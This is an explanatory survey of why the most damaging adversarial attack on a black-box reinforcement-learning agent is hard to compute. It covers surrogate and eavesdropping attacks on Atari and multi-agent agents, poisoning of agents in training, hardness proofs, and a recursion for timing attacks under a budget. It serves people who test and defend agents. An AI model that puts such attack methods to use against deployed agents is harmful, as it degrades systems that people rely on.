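# Why the best attack on a black-box agent is hard to compute, and how simple attack rules are used instead

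## What it means to attack an agent from the outside

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a warehouse robot, and a language model that browses the web for a user. An adversarial attack is deliberate interference that makes an agent act badly, often through changes to its inputs that are too slight for a person to notice. Computer scientists call the agent under attack the victim, even when the attacker is a tester working for the agent's owner.

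Attackers and testers often cannot look inside the victim, because its owner keeps the code and the weights (the numbers set by training) private. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack on a machine learning system white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, though a black-box attacker may be able to send queries and read the answers. A black-box tester would still like to find the most damaging attack, since a victim that withstands it withstands the rest. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. In practice people use attack rules, which are procedures that pick a target or a moment with little computation, but with no proof that they pick the best one.

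### The victim and its surroundings

Researchers usually describe the victim's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the surroundings are in some state and the agent picks an action. A number called the reward then measures how well things went, and the surroundings move to a new state, partly by chance. In the video game Pong, the state is the position and speed of the ball and the two paddles, the actions move one paddle, and the reward is a point won or lost. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) attacked agents that play Atari games. They had to stack four consecutive screen images into one state to meet this condition, because a single image does not show motion, such as which way the ball is going in Pong.

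In symbols the process is a list of five items, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

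V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides.

Most agents outside games never see the full state. A robot's camera image, for example, leaves things out. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, therefore uses a partially observable process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. An attacker can exploit the gap between state and observation by altering only the numbers that reach the victim, without altering the state itself, which would require changing the world or the simulator.

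### The attacker's problem

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes four things an attacker can change at every step: the state, the observation sent to the victim, the action the victim sends back, and the reward. For a self-driving car, that could mean moving an obstacle, altering the camera image, changing the steering angle or reporting a false score. Schott and colleagues point out that a forged observation does harm only if it changes the victim's decision, whereas even one change to the transitions alters the rest of the run.

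The attacker also faces limits. McMahan and colleagues write them as a set of permitted manipulations, which can depend on what the attacker is manipulating: a forged image may have to resemble the true one, for example. An attack budget may cap the strength of each change (often as a number ε, the most by which any single entry of the observation may move), the number of steps at which the attacker acts, or the number of agents in a team that the attacker touches. If ν stands for the attacker's own policy and V(π, ν) for the value that the victim still collects under attack, the problem is to

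maximise V(π) − V(π, ν) over every ν within the budget.

The difference is the damage. Since V(π) does not depend on the attacker, maximising the damage means pushing the victim's reward as low as possible. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the objective this way. The ν that achieves this is the optimal attack, called a best response to the victim in game theory. Other goals can be modelled by changing the attacker's reward. McMahan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the victim to imitate a chosen policy as often as possible.

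Many attacks in the literature have the easier goal of finding the change that most disturbs the victim's next action. Schott and colleagues distinguish this short-term goal from the long-term one of lowering total reward. In Pong, the two goals differ for much of the game. An attacker who uses the budget while the ball is far away makes the victim move wrongly without lowering its score.

### How much the attacker sees

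"Black-box" covers a wide range of situations. In the most permissive, the attacker can query the victim freely, giving it any observation and seeing which action it takes. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attack of this kind, in which the attacker cannot see the policy network's structure or parameters but queries it and trains an imitation, called a surrogate. Because the attacker can see inside the surrogate, it can calculate which small change to the input would most reduce the probability of the surrogate's most likely action. The same change often fools the victim too, which researchers call transfer. Free querying also lets the attacker explore situations that the victim seldom meets.

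An attacker who can only watch observations and actions can't choose which situations the victim faces, but can still train a surrogate to predict the victim's actions, because each observation is paired with the action the victim took. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this on four Atari games, with victims trained by two standard methods. Random noise alone hurt agents that hadn't been trained with it, so the researchers first trained the victims with noise to make them more robust. They then used a surrogate trained on eavesdropped data to perturb the victim's observations at every step. In all four games, the damage was comparable to that done by an attacker with much more access, who could train a copy of the victim in the game itself. An attacker who also sees the rewards can estimate which moments matter and attack only then, which is the idea behind timing rules.

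With observations alone, the attacker does not know what the victim did or what it is trying to do. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a network to predict the next screen image, reasoning that the victim's habits affect how the image changes. Attacks built on this network were generally weaker, except in Breakout. The researchers explain that nothing on Breakout's screen moves outside the victim's control, so the network learned the victim's policy almost directly. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) used observations to attack teams of agents. They trained a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then chose perturbations that made the prediction fail, so that the agents no longer had a common picture of their surroundings. A thousand steps of recorded observations could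 be enough for this attack.

The weakest attacker can disturb agents' observations but cannot read them. Most attackers in that position inject random noise. Andam and colleagues instead added fixed patterns that push each agent's observation in a direction perpendicular to every other agent's. Of the 22 tasks they tested, the patterns worked better than random noise on the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but barely better in three of the six StarCraft battles. Even this attacker knows the number of agents, the length of their observations and the range of values these can take.

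More access can never make the optimal attack weaker, because the attacker can ignore anything that doesn't help. But a particular attack with more access can do worse than one with less. In 6 of the 10 food-gathering tasks, one of Andam and colleagues' two attacks matched or outperformed an imitation attack that could also learn from the victims' actions. The imitation attack targeted each agent's best action separately, while the other two targeted the coordination a team needs. A weak result from a well-informed attack is therefore poor evidence of how much damage was possible.

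Papers that report black-box attacks can also assume quite different access to the victim's environment, which is separate from access to the victim itself. The attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* knows nothing of the victim's internals but can practise freely in the unattacked environment and builds a substitute policy. Inkawhich and colleagues call such unbounded access to the environment "rather unrealistic" and rule it out.

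### Finished agents and agents in training

All the experiments above concern finished agents, whose policy π no longer changes. NIST calls attacks on them deployment-time attacks and distinguishes them from training-time attacks, or poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, the model's parameters or the training code. An agent that learns by trial and error can be attacked in more ways. Andam and colleagues list work in which the attacker tampers with rewards, the environment, observations or actions during training, so that the agent learns a policy the attacker chose.

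Attacking a finished agent and attacking one in training are different mathematical problems. Against a finished agent, the attacker looks for the best ν while π stays fixed. During training, π changes in response to every intervention, so the attacker has to predict what the victim will learn. For example, false rewards can ruin an agent that is still learning, but a finished policy does not normally use rewards.

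### What "hard" means

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as their working definition of "efficient". A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would yield one for all of those quickly checkable problems, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most experts believe they are harder. An approximation method may fall short of the best answer but guarantees a stated fraction of it, such as half the greatest possible damage. For some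 problems, achieving even that guarantee is NP-hard.

"NP-hard" does not mean "takes exponential time", as a recent result about 3-SAT shows. 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-hard problem, asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. For years, many hardness results relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which said that every method for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, but 3-SAT remains NP-hard. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that the new method gives nothing new for other NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman. It doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice either, because the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory,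 as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026).

### Counting schedules

Suppose a game lasts 10 steps and the budget allows interference at 2 of them. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible schedules, so a tester can try them all. If the game lasts 1,000 steps and the budget allows interference at 20, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ schedules, and trying each one once would take about 10²⁵ years at a billion trials a second. Where chance affects the outcome, each schedule would also need more than one trial. Andam and colleagues averaged over 50 runs for each result.

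That number doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because a problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. Suppose a town is laid out as a grid, 20 blocks by 20, and you want the quickest walk from one corner to the opposite one, always heading east or south. There are about 138 billion routes. But the quickest way to any crossing must come through one of the two crossings just before it, so a laptop can find the answer almost instantly by working out the best time for each of the 441 crossings in turn.

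Algebra has an even closer pair of cases, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are both sums over the same list of products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for a 20-by-20 table, except that half the products in the determinant carry a minus sign. Schoolbook elimination computes the determinant in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the permanent, and in November 2026 Anthropic proved that it can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

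Whether a tester can find the best attack in practice depends on whether the problem has structure that rules out most options without trying them. If every attack on the 1,000-step game did a fixed amount of damage regardless of the others, the tester could measure each step once and take the top 20. But attacks on an agent often interact. In the 10-step game, for example, the victim might lose 4 points if attacked only at step 3, 3 points if attacked only at step 8, and none if attacked at any other single step, because it recovers. If attacked at both steps 5 and 6, it might have no time to recover and lose 10 points. A rule that scores each step separately would pick steps 3 and 8 and do 7 points of damage, if their effects add up, while the best schedule would do 10.

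The shortfall of 3 points is the rule's regret, which anyone can find here by trying all 45 schedules. In the long game, the same rule needs 1,000 measurements instead of 10⁴¹, but nobody can make all 10⁴¹ to find its regret. Hardness proofs can show that for some victims, no efficient method is likely to match the best attack in every case, but they don't give the size of the shortfall for the particular victim being tested. The remaining question is how much damage a simple rule leaves undone, and against which victims.

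## Proofs that the best attack is hard to compute

Most hardness proofs in this area use a reduction, which is a way of translating one problem into another. The proof starts with a problem that nobody can solve efficiently and turns each case of it into a victim, built so that the best attack on the victim reveals the answer. An efficient method for finding best attacks would then solve the original problem efficiently too. These victims are often too strange for anyone to deploy, which limits what a tester can conclude from the proofs.

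Most of the victims in these proofs have a memory. If a victim has finished training and its action depends only on the present state, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved efficiently. A victim that remembers earlier steps can make the result of the last move depend on the whole run, so the attacker can no longer plan from the present state alone.

### A victim that hides a parity

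In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) built a hard victim inside a very small game, with two possible states at each step and two actions each for the attacker and the victim. They started from a problem called learning parity with noise. The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. Someone chooses a secret set of positions and gives out random strings, each labeled with the parity of its bits in those positions. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings. Suppose the strings have four bits and the secret positions are 1 and 3.

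| String | Bits in positions 1 and 3 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each string gives the learner one equation about which positions are secret, and these four equations have a single solution, positions 1 and 3. For strings of n bits, slightly more than n examples are usually enough to determine the secret positions, and Gaussian elimination finds them in polynomial time.

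This method fails when the labels are noisy. Suppose each label is wrong with probability α, where α is below one half, and the third label above is wrong. The four equations then have a different unique solution, positions 1, 2 and 4, and nothing in the examples reveals the mistake. More examples would reveal that some labels are wrong, but not which ones. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for long strings, and cryptographers have based schemes on the belief that none exists.

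The reduction turns this into a game of n + 1 steps. At the start of each run, the victim draws a random string and its noisy label, then plays the string one bit per step. The attacker has two actions, which either count the current bit or skip it. The state starts at 0 and flips whenever the attacker counts a 1, so after n steps it equals the parity of the counted bits. On the last step, the victim plays the label, and the attacker earns 1 if the state matches the label and 0 otherwise.

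With α = 0.1, an attacker who counts exactly the secret positions wins 90% of runs. Any other fixed choice of positions wins exactly half, because two different parities agree on half of all strings. For 20-bit strings, only one of the 1,048,576 possible choices wins more than half the time. An attack rule that scores each position separately would give every position a score of 50%, unless the secret set has only one member. Improving a guess one position at a time doesn't work either, because a guess that is right about 19 of the 20 positions scores no better than a random one.

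An attacker can also record the victim's moves and try to deduce the secret set, but each recorded run only adds one more string with a noisy label. Bai and colleagues prove that any attack within ε of the best winning rate can be turned into a predictor that gets the true parity wrong on at most a fraction ε/(1 − 2α) of strings. With α = 0.1, an attack that wins 82% of runs would give a predictor that is right on at least 90% of strings. An efficient method for finding nearly optimal attacks would therefore solve parity with noise. The result holds even if the attacker sees the victim's whole string at the start of each run, which can only make the attack easier.

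The victim needs memory because its last move depends on the string it drew at the start. A victim that gets a new policy for every run can have the same effect without memory inside a run, because each policy fixes both the string and the label that follows it. Bai and colleagues use this to show that no polynomial-time attacker is guaranteed to approach, over many runs, the average result of the best single policy, again assuming that parity with noise is hard.

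Their paper also gives an efficient way to learn a Nash equilibrium of such games, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. So learning a policy that is safe against every opponent can be easier than learning to exploit a particular one.

### Victims that learn from the attacker's moves

The parity victim is hard to attack because the attacker doesn't know its secret set. An attacker who knew the set would win at once. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best attack can be hard to compute even when the attacker knows the victim's rule and all the payoffs.

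Two players repeat a single game for T rounds. The victim is a count-based learner, which means that it chooses its move from a tally of how often the attacker has used each action so far. In symbols, it is a function f(c₁, …, cₖ) from the tallies to a probability for each of the victim's actions. The order of the attacker's moves makes no difference to it. The main example is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, in which the victim plays whichever action b would have earned most against the attacker's past moves:

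maximise c₁u(a₁, b) + … + cₖu(aₖ, b)

Here u(a, b) is the victim's payoff when the attacker plays a and the victim plays b. If several actions tie, the victim plays the one whose column is furthest left in the payoff table.

ERM is the best rule if the attacker's moves are random draws from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can exploit a victim that assumes they are. Ahmadi and colleagues compare this to a pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money. Because the rule never changes, the victim still has a fixed policy with memory, and the optimal attack is still a best response to that policy.

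The simplest attack rule against such a victim is to predict its next move and pick the action with the highest payoff against that move. This greedy rule can fail badly. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the attacker's payoff and the second is the victim's.

| | Victim plays left | Victim plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays a | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Attacker plays b | 1, just over 1 | 100, 0 |

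Action b gives the attacker a higher payoff than a whatever the victim does, so a greedy attacker always plays b. The victim comes to expect b and plays left, and the attacker gets 1 per round, or 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. An attacker who alternates a and b gets nothing for each a, but each a shifts the victim's totals towards right, and the b that follows yields 100, for a total of 50,000 over 1,000 rounds. The paper uses an arbitrarily large number instead of 100, so the greedy rule's share of the best payoff can be as small as one likes.

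### The prime-number game

In some games, no short repeating pattern, such as alternating two moves, does nearly as well as the best attack. Ahmadi and colleagues built a game to show this. The attacker has one action for each of several different primes, plus an action named Done. The attacker earns a large prize if both players choose Done, and nothing otherwise.

For each prime after the first, the victim has a pair of columns that compare it with the first prime. Suppose the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Each time the attacker plays the action for 2, the "2 against 3" column gains 2 points and the other column in that pair loses 2. Each time the attacker plays the action for 3, the first column loses 3 points and the other gains 3. Unless both columns total zero, one of them totals at least 1, and the victim prefers it to Done, whose total stays below 1. The victim therefore plays Done only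 when the columns in every pair total zero.

If the attacker plays the three actions x, y and z times, the balance condition is 2x = 3y = 5z. The smallest solution makes all three products 30, with x = 15, y = 10 and z = 6. Those moves take 31 rounds, and the attacker collects the prize in round 32. In general, if M is the product of the primes p₁, …, pₖ, the prize comes no earlier than round

1 + M/p₁ + M/p₂ + … + M/pₖ.

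For the first six primes, M is 30,030 and the six counts are 15,015, 10,010, 6,006, 4,290, 2,730 and 2,310.

| Primes | Attacker's actions | Earliest round with any payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 32 |
| 11, 13, 17, 19 | 5 | 12,901 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 7 | 40,362 |

With the first six primes, a tester who gives up at round 40,000 has seen a payoff of zero, whatever moves they tried. No repeating pattern whose length is polynomial in the number of actions and the size of the payoffs can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. But an attacker who knows the payoffs can easily compute the best attack, because finding the counts takes only multiplication and division. The game therefore shows that good attacks can be very long, but we need a separate proof that they can be hard to find.

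### Turning a logic puzzle into a victim

That proof starts from 3-SAT, with its true-or-false variables and three-part conditions. Ahmadi and colleagues give the attacker two actions for each variable, one to set it to true and one to set it to false, plus an action called Done. The victim has one action for each variable, one for each condition, and Done. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. With n variables it lasts n + 1 rounds, just enough to set each variable once and then play Done.

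With three variables, each setting move changes the victim's totals as follows. A variable's column gets 0 if the move sets that variable and −2 if it sets another. A condition's column gets −4 if the move makes the condition true and 0 if it doesn't. Done gets −1. After three moves the totals are:

| Victim's column | Attacker did what the puzzle requires | Attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | −4 (set once) | −2 or 0 (set two or three times) |
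| A condition | −4 or lower (true) | 0 (false) |
| Done | −3 | −3 |

The victim plays the column with the highest total. That column is Done if the attacker has set every variable once and made every condition true. A single repeated variable or false condition gives some other column a total above −3. If the victim plays Done in the fourth round, the attacker also plays Done and collects a prize L. An attacker who always finds the best sequence therefore finds a solution to the puzzle whenever there is one.

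A large L makes it hard even to approximate the best payoff. Without the prize, the attacker in the three-variable game can earn at most 16. If L is 1,601 and the prize can be won, 1% of the best payoff is more than 16, so a method that guarantees even 1% has to win the prize. The same argument works for any smaller percentage with a larger L. So it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff against ERM. Ahmadi and colleagues also use many copies of the game side by side to prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a payoff within T^0.9 of the best, or within T raised to any other power below 1.

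The proof needs a single prize much larger than all the other payoffs. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still NP-hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that stay small compared with the number of rounds.

### Learners with a regret guarantee

ERM also does not guarantee low regret, while better learning rules do. A learner's regret is the payoff it would have earned from its best fixed action in hindsight, minus the payoff it did earn. (This is different from the regret of an attack rule.) A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret rule. It plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where the step size η sets how quickly the learner reacts.

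In zero-sum games this guarantee makes the attacker's problem easy. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that the greedy rule is nearly optimal against every no-regret learner. Let v be the value of the game, the highest average payoff per round that the attacker can guarantee against any opponent. The attacker earns at least v in each round by best-responding to the learner's current probabilities, and so earns at least vT over T rounds. No attack can earn more than vT plus the learner's regret, because some fixed strategy for the learner would have limited the attacker to v per round. If the regret is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds, the greedy attacker's average payoff is within 0.02 of the best possible.

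The hardness that Ahmadi and colleagues proved for zero-sum games depends on the victim using ERM or something similarly exploitable. An attacker who only wants to do damage is playing a zero-sum game, since the victim's loss is the attacker's gain. If the game is repeated and the victim is a no-regret learner, this attacker can simply be greedy, as long as it knows or can easily compute the learner's current probabilities.

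The problem is hard again when the game is not zero-sum, as when a seller wants a high price from a bidding program. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves this for attackers facing multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total payoff within cT of the best over T rounds, for some constant c > 0. Any efficient method must therefore sometimes lose a fixed amount per round compared with the best attack, however long the game. The proof is a reduction from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The result holds even with a step size of 1/T^0.99, when the learner changes its behaviour very slowly. With a step size of zero, the learner never adapts and the problem becomes easy.

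Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to a much wider class, mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff has fallen far behind another's. The problem stays hard even when the attacker can randomise in every round, which makes some one-shot games easier to solve. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly linked. It is NP-hard even to tell networks with a large set of this kind from networks whose largest such set is at most 1/128 of that size. In their game, the attacker first "activates" a point and then "harvests" it for reward. The learner has extra actions that cut the reward when the attacker has activated two linked points.

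### Victims with a fixed number of internal states

Computer scientists studied how to exploit a limited opponent long before these results. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (1994), Fortnow and Whang considered opponents that are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, and its next state depends on its current state and the other player's last move.

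One of their games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the other player enters a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. An attacker who knows the sequence ends up earning 4 per round, while one who doesn't enter it earns at most 1. A lock with n states has a sequence of n − 1 moves, and every strategy fails to enter some such sequence in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. For a lock with 21 states, that is more than a million rounds, and faster computers would not help because the obstacle is missing information.

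In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the attacker wins if the two match. Fortnow and Whang found an attack for this game that defeats every finite automaton in polynomial time and a polynomial number of rounds. The attacker can always win the current round by predicting the victim's move, so the victim cannot reward or punish earlier behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, predicting a defection doesn't help much because no reply to it earns more than 1, so the attacker has to steer the victim into cooperating.

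Their results are worse for the attacker when the opponent is more powerful than an automaton. They built an opponent for the endless Prisoner's Dilemma that needs only polynomial time to choose each move. An ideal attacker can average 4 per round against it, but no attacker that a computer could run averages more than 2.5. The opponent divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last, and works through a list of all possible programs, running one per phase for a set number of steps. If the program predicts a move that the attacker made earlier, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Any attacker that is itself a program eventually gets caught this way, again and again. To escape, the attacker would have to know which programs ever finish running, and no program can work that out in general.

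A best attack may not exist. Against one automaton with random transitions, the attacker can expect to earn 1 − 2⁻ᵏ per round in Matching Pennies by playing tails k times and heads from then on. A larger k always earns more, but an attacker who plays tails forever loses every round.

*Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) explores which automata are easy to attack and which are hard. In one type, a biased coin in each state decides the victim's action, but the attacker's move still determines the next state. The paper gives an efficient method for attacking these automata when random moves visit all the states reasonably quickly, a condition that excludes combination locks. The method builds an approximate copy of the victim from its observed actions, then plays the best repeating cycle against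 the copy, much as later attackers use a surrogate.

If chance also affects the next state, the attacker loses track of which state the victim is in. Freund and colleagues proved that for an automaton of this type with n states, even approximating the best average payoff to within about 1/√n, over a number of rounds polynomial in n, is PSPACE-complete. The problem is this hard even when the attacker has a complete description of the automaton.

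An attacker can still learn efficiently to exploit some victims with long memories, however. Freund and colleagues also studied a game called contract, which pays the attacker only when both players sign. One of their opponents signs only while the share of past rounds in which both signed is below some threshold. A finite automaton might need exponentially many states to imitate opponents that use simple statistics of the entire history, as this one does, but there is an efficient method for learning to exploit them. Opponents that can run an arbitrary small circuit on recent moves can behave almost like random number generators, and Freund and colleagues expect no efficient method to work against all of them.

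### Forcing a victim to learn a chosen policy

When the victim is still in training, the attacker may not know whether any attack can succeed. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who controls another agent, the victim's peer, while the victim learns. The attacker tries to make the victim learn a chosen target policy by changing only the peer's behaviour, not the rewards or the rules of the environment.

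Their small example shows how this can be impossible. The peer picks a or b, and the victim picks a, b or "do nothing". The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, r for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose the attacker wants doing nothing to earn the victim at least 0.05 more on average than any other choice. If the peer picks a with probability p, the victim can earn the larger of p and 1 − p on average by trying to match it, which is never below 0.5. With r = 0.6, the attack works for any p from 0.45 to 0.55. With r = 0.4, no value of p works. An attack is always possible if the attacker can change the rewards without limit, in this case by raising r above 1.

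Mohammadi and colleagues prove, again by a reduction from 3-SAT, that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard when there are many states. The peer's policy affects both how much the victim earns in each state and how often the victim reaches it, and these two effects multiply. Checking a proposed attack can still be quick in environments where every policy keeps visiting every state, because it is enough to test whether the victim could do as well, within the margin, by changing the target policy in a single state. The hardness proof does not require a victim with memory, so memory is not the only source of hardness.

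### What the proofs assume

These results rest on different assumptions, and some need none at all.

| Result | Victim | Attacker knows the victim's rule | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Remembers a string with a secret parity | No | Parity with noise is hard |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | ERM, zero-sum games with a large prize | Yes | P ≠ NP |
| Assos and colleagues | Multiplicative weights, games that need not be zero-sum | Yes | P ≠ NP |
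| Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Mean-based learners, games that need not be zero-sum | Yes | P ≠ NP |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Learns a best response to its peer | Yes | P ≠ NP |
| Freund and colleagues | Automaton with random transitions | Yes | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Fortnow and Whang | Combination lock | No | None |

An NP-hardness proof rules out an efficient general method only if P differs from NP, a question that was still open in early December 2026. If P equalled NP, the middle four results would no longer rule out such a method. The automaton result needs only that P differs from PSPACE, which is a weaker assumption. The parity result needs the strongest assumption in the table. Anyone can quickly test a proposed secret set on fresh examples, so parity with noise would be easy if P equalled NP, and it could turn out to be easy even if P differs from NP.

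None of these proofs uses the exponential time hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them. The refutation does remove the basis for saying that an attack must take exponential time because 3-SAT does. It also rules out an extension suggested by Assos and colleagues, whose proof needs the number of actions to grow as some power of the number of rounds. They suggested that the hypothesis might give hardness for smaller games. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't by itself speed up attacks, because translating an attack problem into 3-SAT can enlarge it enough to cancel the gain.

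The NP-hardness results all concern the worst case, so they don't show how common hard victims are. The 3-SAT victim's payoffs were chosen to encode a logic puzzle, and there is no obvious reason why a network trained to play Pong would contain one.

Ahmadi and colleagues provide some evidence about typical games. They drew payoffs at random, with 500 games for each setting, and measured how much more an attacker gains against ERM from the best sequence of moves than from the best fixed strategy it could announce in advance. The advantage was substantial in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions, but it was consistently small in games where the two players' payoffs were independent. Planning ahead against ERM is therefore often worthwhile for an attacker who wants only to do damage. The experiment didn't measure how hard the best sequences were to find, or how close a simple attack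 rule would have come to them.

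## Cases where the best attack, or a provably good one, can be computed

Most of the hard victims above have a memory. If a victim has no memory and has stopped learning, an attacker can find the optimal attack with the standard methods for training agents, and McMahan and colleagues prove that the computation required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Some victims that learn or remember are also manageable, if their memory is short or the attacker knows how they behave.

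### The attacker's own decision process

Once the victim is trained, its policy π doesn't change, so it takes each action with a fixed probability for a given observation. The attacker can therefore treat the victim and its environment together as one Markov decision process and look for the best policy in it.

McMahan and colleagues split every time step into four moves, one for each thing the attacker can change.

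| Move | Attacker has seen | Attacker may replace | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State s | The state | The surroundings produce an observation o |
| 2 | s, o | The observation | The victim picks an action a |
| 3 | s, o, a | The action | The surroundings produce a reward r |
| 4 | s, o, a, r | The reward | The next state arrives |

The second column lists the states of the new process, along with any changes the attacker has already made. The attacker needs this short record because, for example, the effect of replacing an action depends on the state the attacker set two moves earlier. Once the next state arrives, the attacker can discard everything before it.

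The attacker collects its own reward only at the fourth move. Discounting by γ at every move would apply the discount four times per step, so the new process discounts by γ^(1/4) per move instead. With γ = 0.99, the factor per move is about 0.9975, which gives 0.99 over four moves.

McMahan and colleagues tried this on a 10-by-10 grid in which the victim walks from one corner to the opposite one. It loses 20 points whenever it enters a lava cell, and earns 1 point for reaching the goal and 1 for each further step it stays there. With 100 cells, 100 possible observations, five actions and three reward values, the attacker's process has at most 210,100 states, which is small for a computer. Without an attack, the victim scored 3 in 20 steps. The attacker could interfere only in two unguarded areas near the edges, but the best forged observations lowered the score to −100 and the best forged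 actions to −160.

The attacker doesn't need to know π or the rules of the environment in advance. It can use an ordinary learning algorithm instead of computing a plan, treating each new run as another victim with the same policy. The number of runs it needs is again polynomial in the size of the problem. But it must see the true state, the observation, the action and the reward at every step, which is much more than many black-box attackers can see.

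Finding the best defence is harder than finding the best attack. If the attacker can forge observations, the victim no longer knows its true state. McMahan and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately optimal defence is then NP-hard. Their proof takes any decision problem with incomplete observations and adds an attacker whose only permitted forgery in each state is the observation from the original problem. The best defence against this attacker solves the original problem. A tester may therefore be able to find the most damaging attack on a small agent even though the agent's owner has no efficient way to find the policy that limits the damage best.

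### Adding a limit on the number of attacks

The process above limits what the attacker can do at each step, but not how many steps it can attack. To add that limit, we can include the number of attacks left in the state. Suppose the victim sees the full state, always picks the action π(s) in state s, and plays for a fixed number of steps T without discounting. Let L(t, s, k) be the lowest average reward to which the attacker can hold the victim from step t onwards, starting in state s with k attacks left. The attacker compares two numbers:

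wait = R(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · L(t+1, s′, k)

attack = the minimum, over permitted forgeries õ, of R(s, π(õ)) + Σ P(s, π(õ), s′) · L(t+1, s′, k−1)

The sums run over all possible next states s′. L(t, s, k) is the smaller of the two numbers, or the first when k = 0. The agent earns nothing after the last step, so L(T+1, s, k) = 0, and a computer can fill in the table backwards from there. Waiting keeps k attacks for later, so the best attacker attacks only when doing so now causes more harm than the saved attack could cause later.

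The 10-step game described earlier shows how this differs from scoring each step separately. An attack at step 3 did 4 points of damage and one at step 8 did 3, while attacking at both steps 5 and 6 did 10. The state has to record whether the victim is still recovering from an attack.

| Step | Victim | Attacks left | Damage if the attacker attacks now | Damage if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
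| 8 | Steady | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Recovering | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | Steady | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | Steady | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 10 |

Each entry is the total damage from that step on, assuming the best choices later. Under the recursion, the attacker skips a guaranteed 4 points at step 3 because two attacks saved for later are worth 10.

A game with 1,000 states, 1,000 steps and 20 attacks needs a table of 1,000 × 1,000 × 21, or 21 million entries. If the victim has four actions and each action can lead to ten states, filling the table takes about a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The table also gives a better attack than any fixed schedule, because the attacker can react to where the victim ends up.

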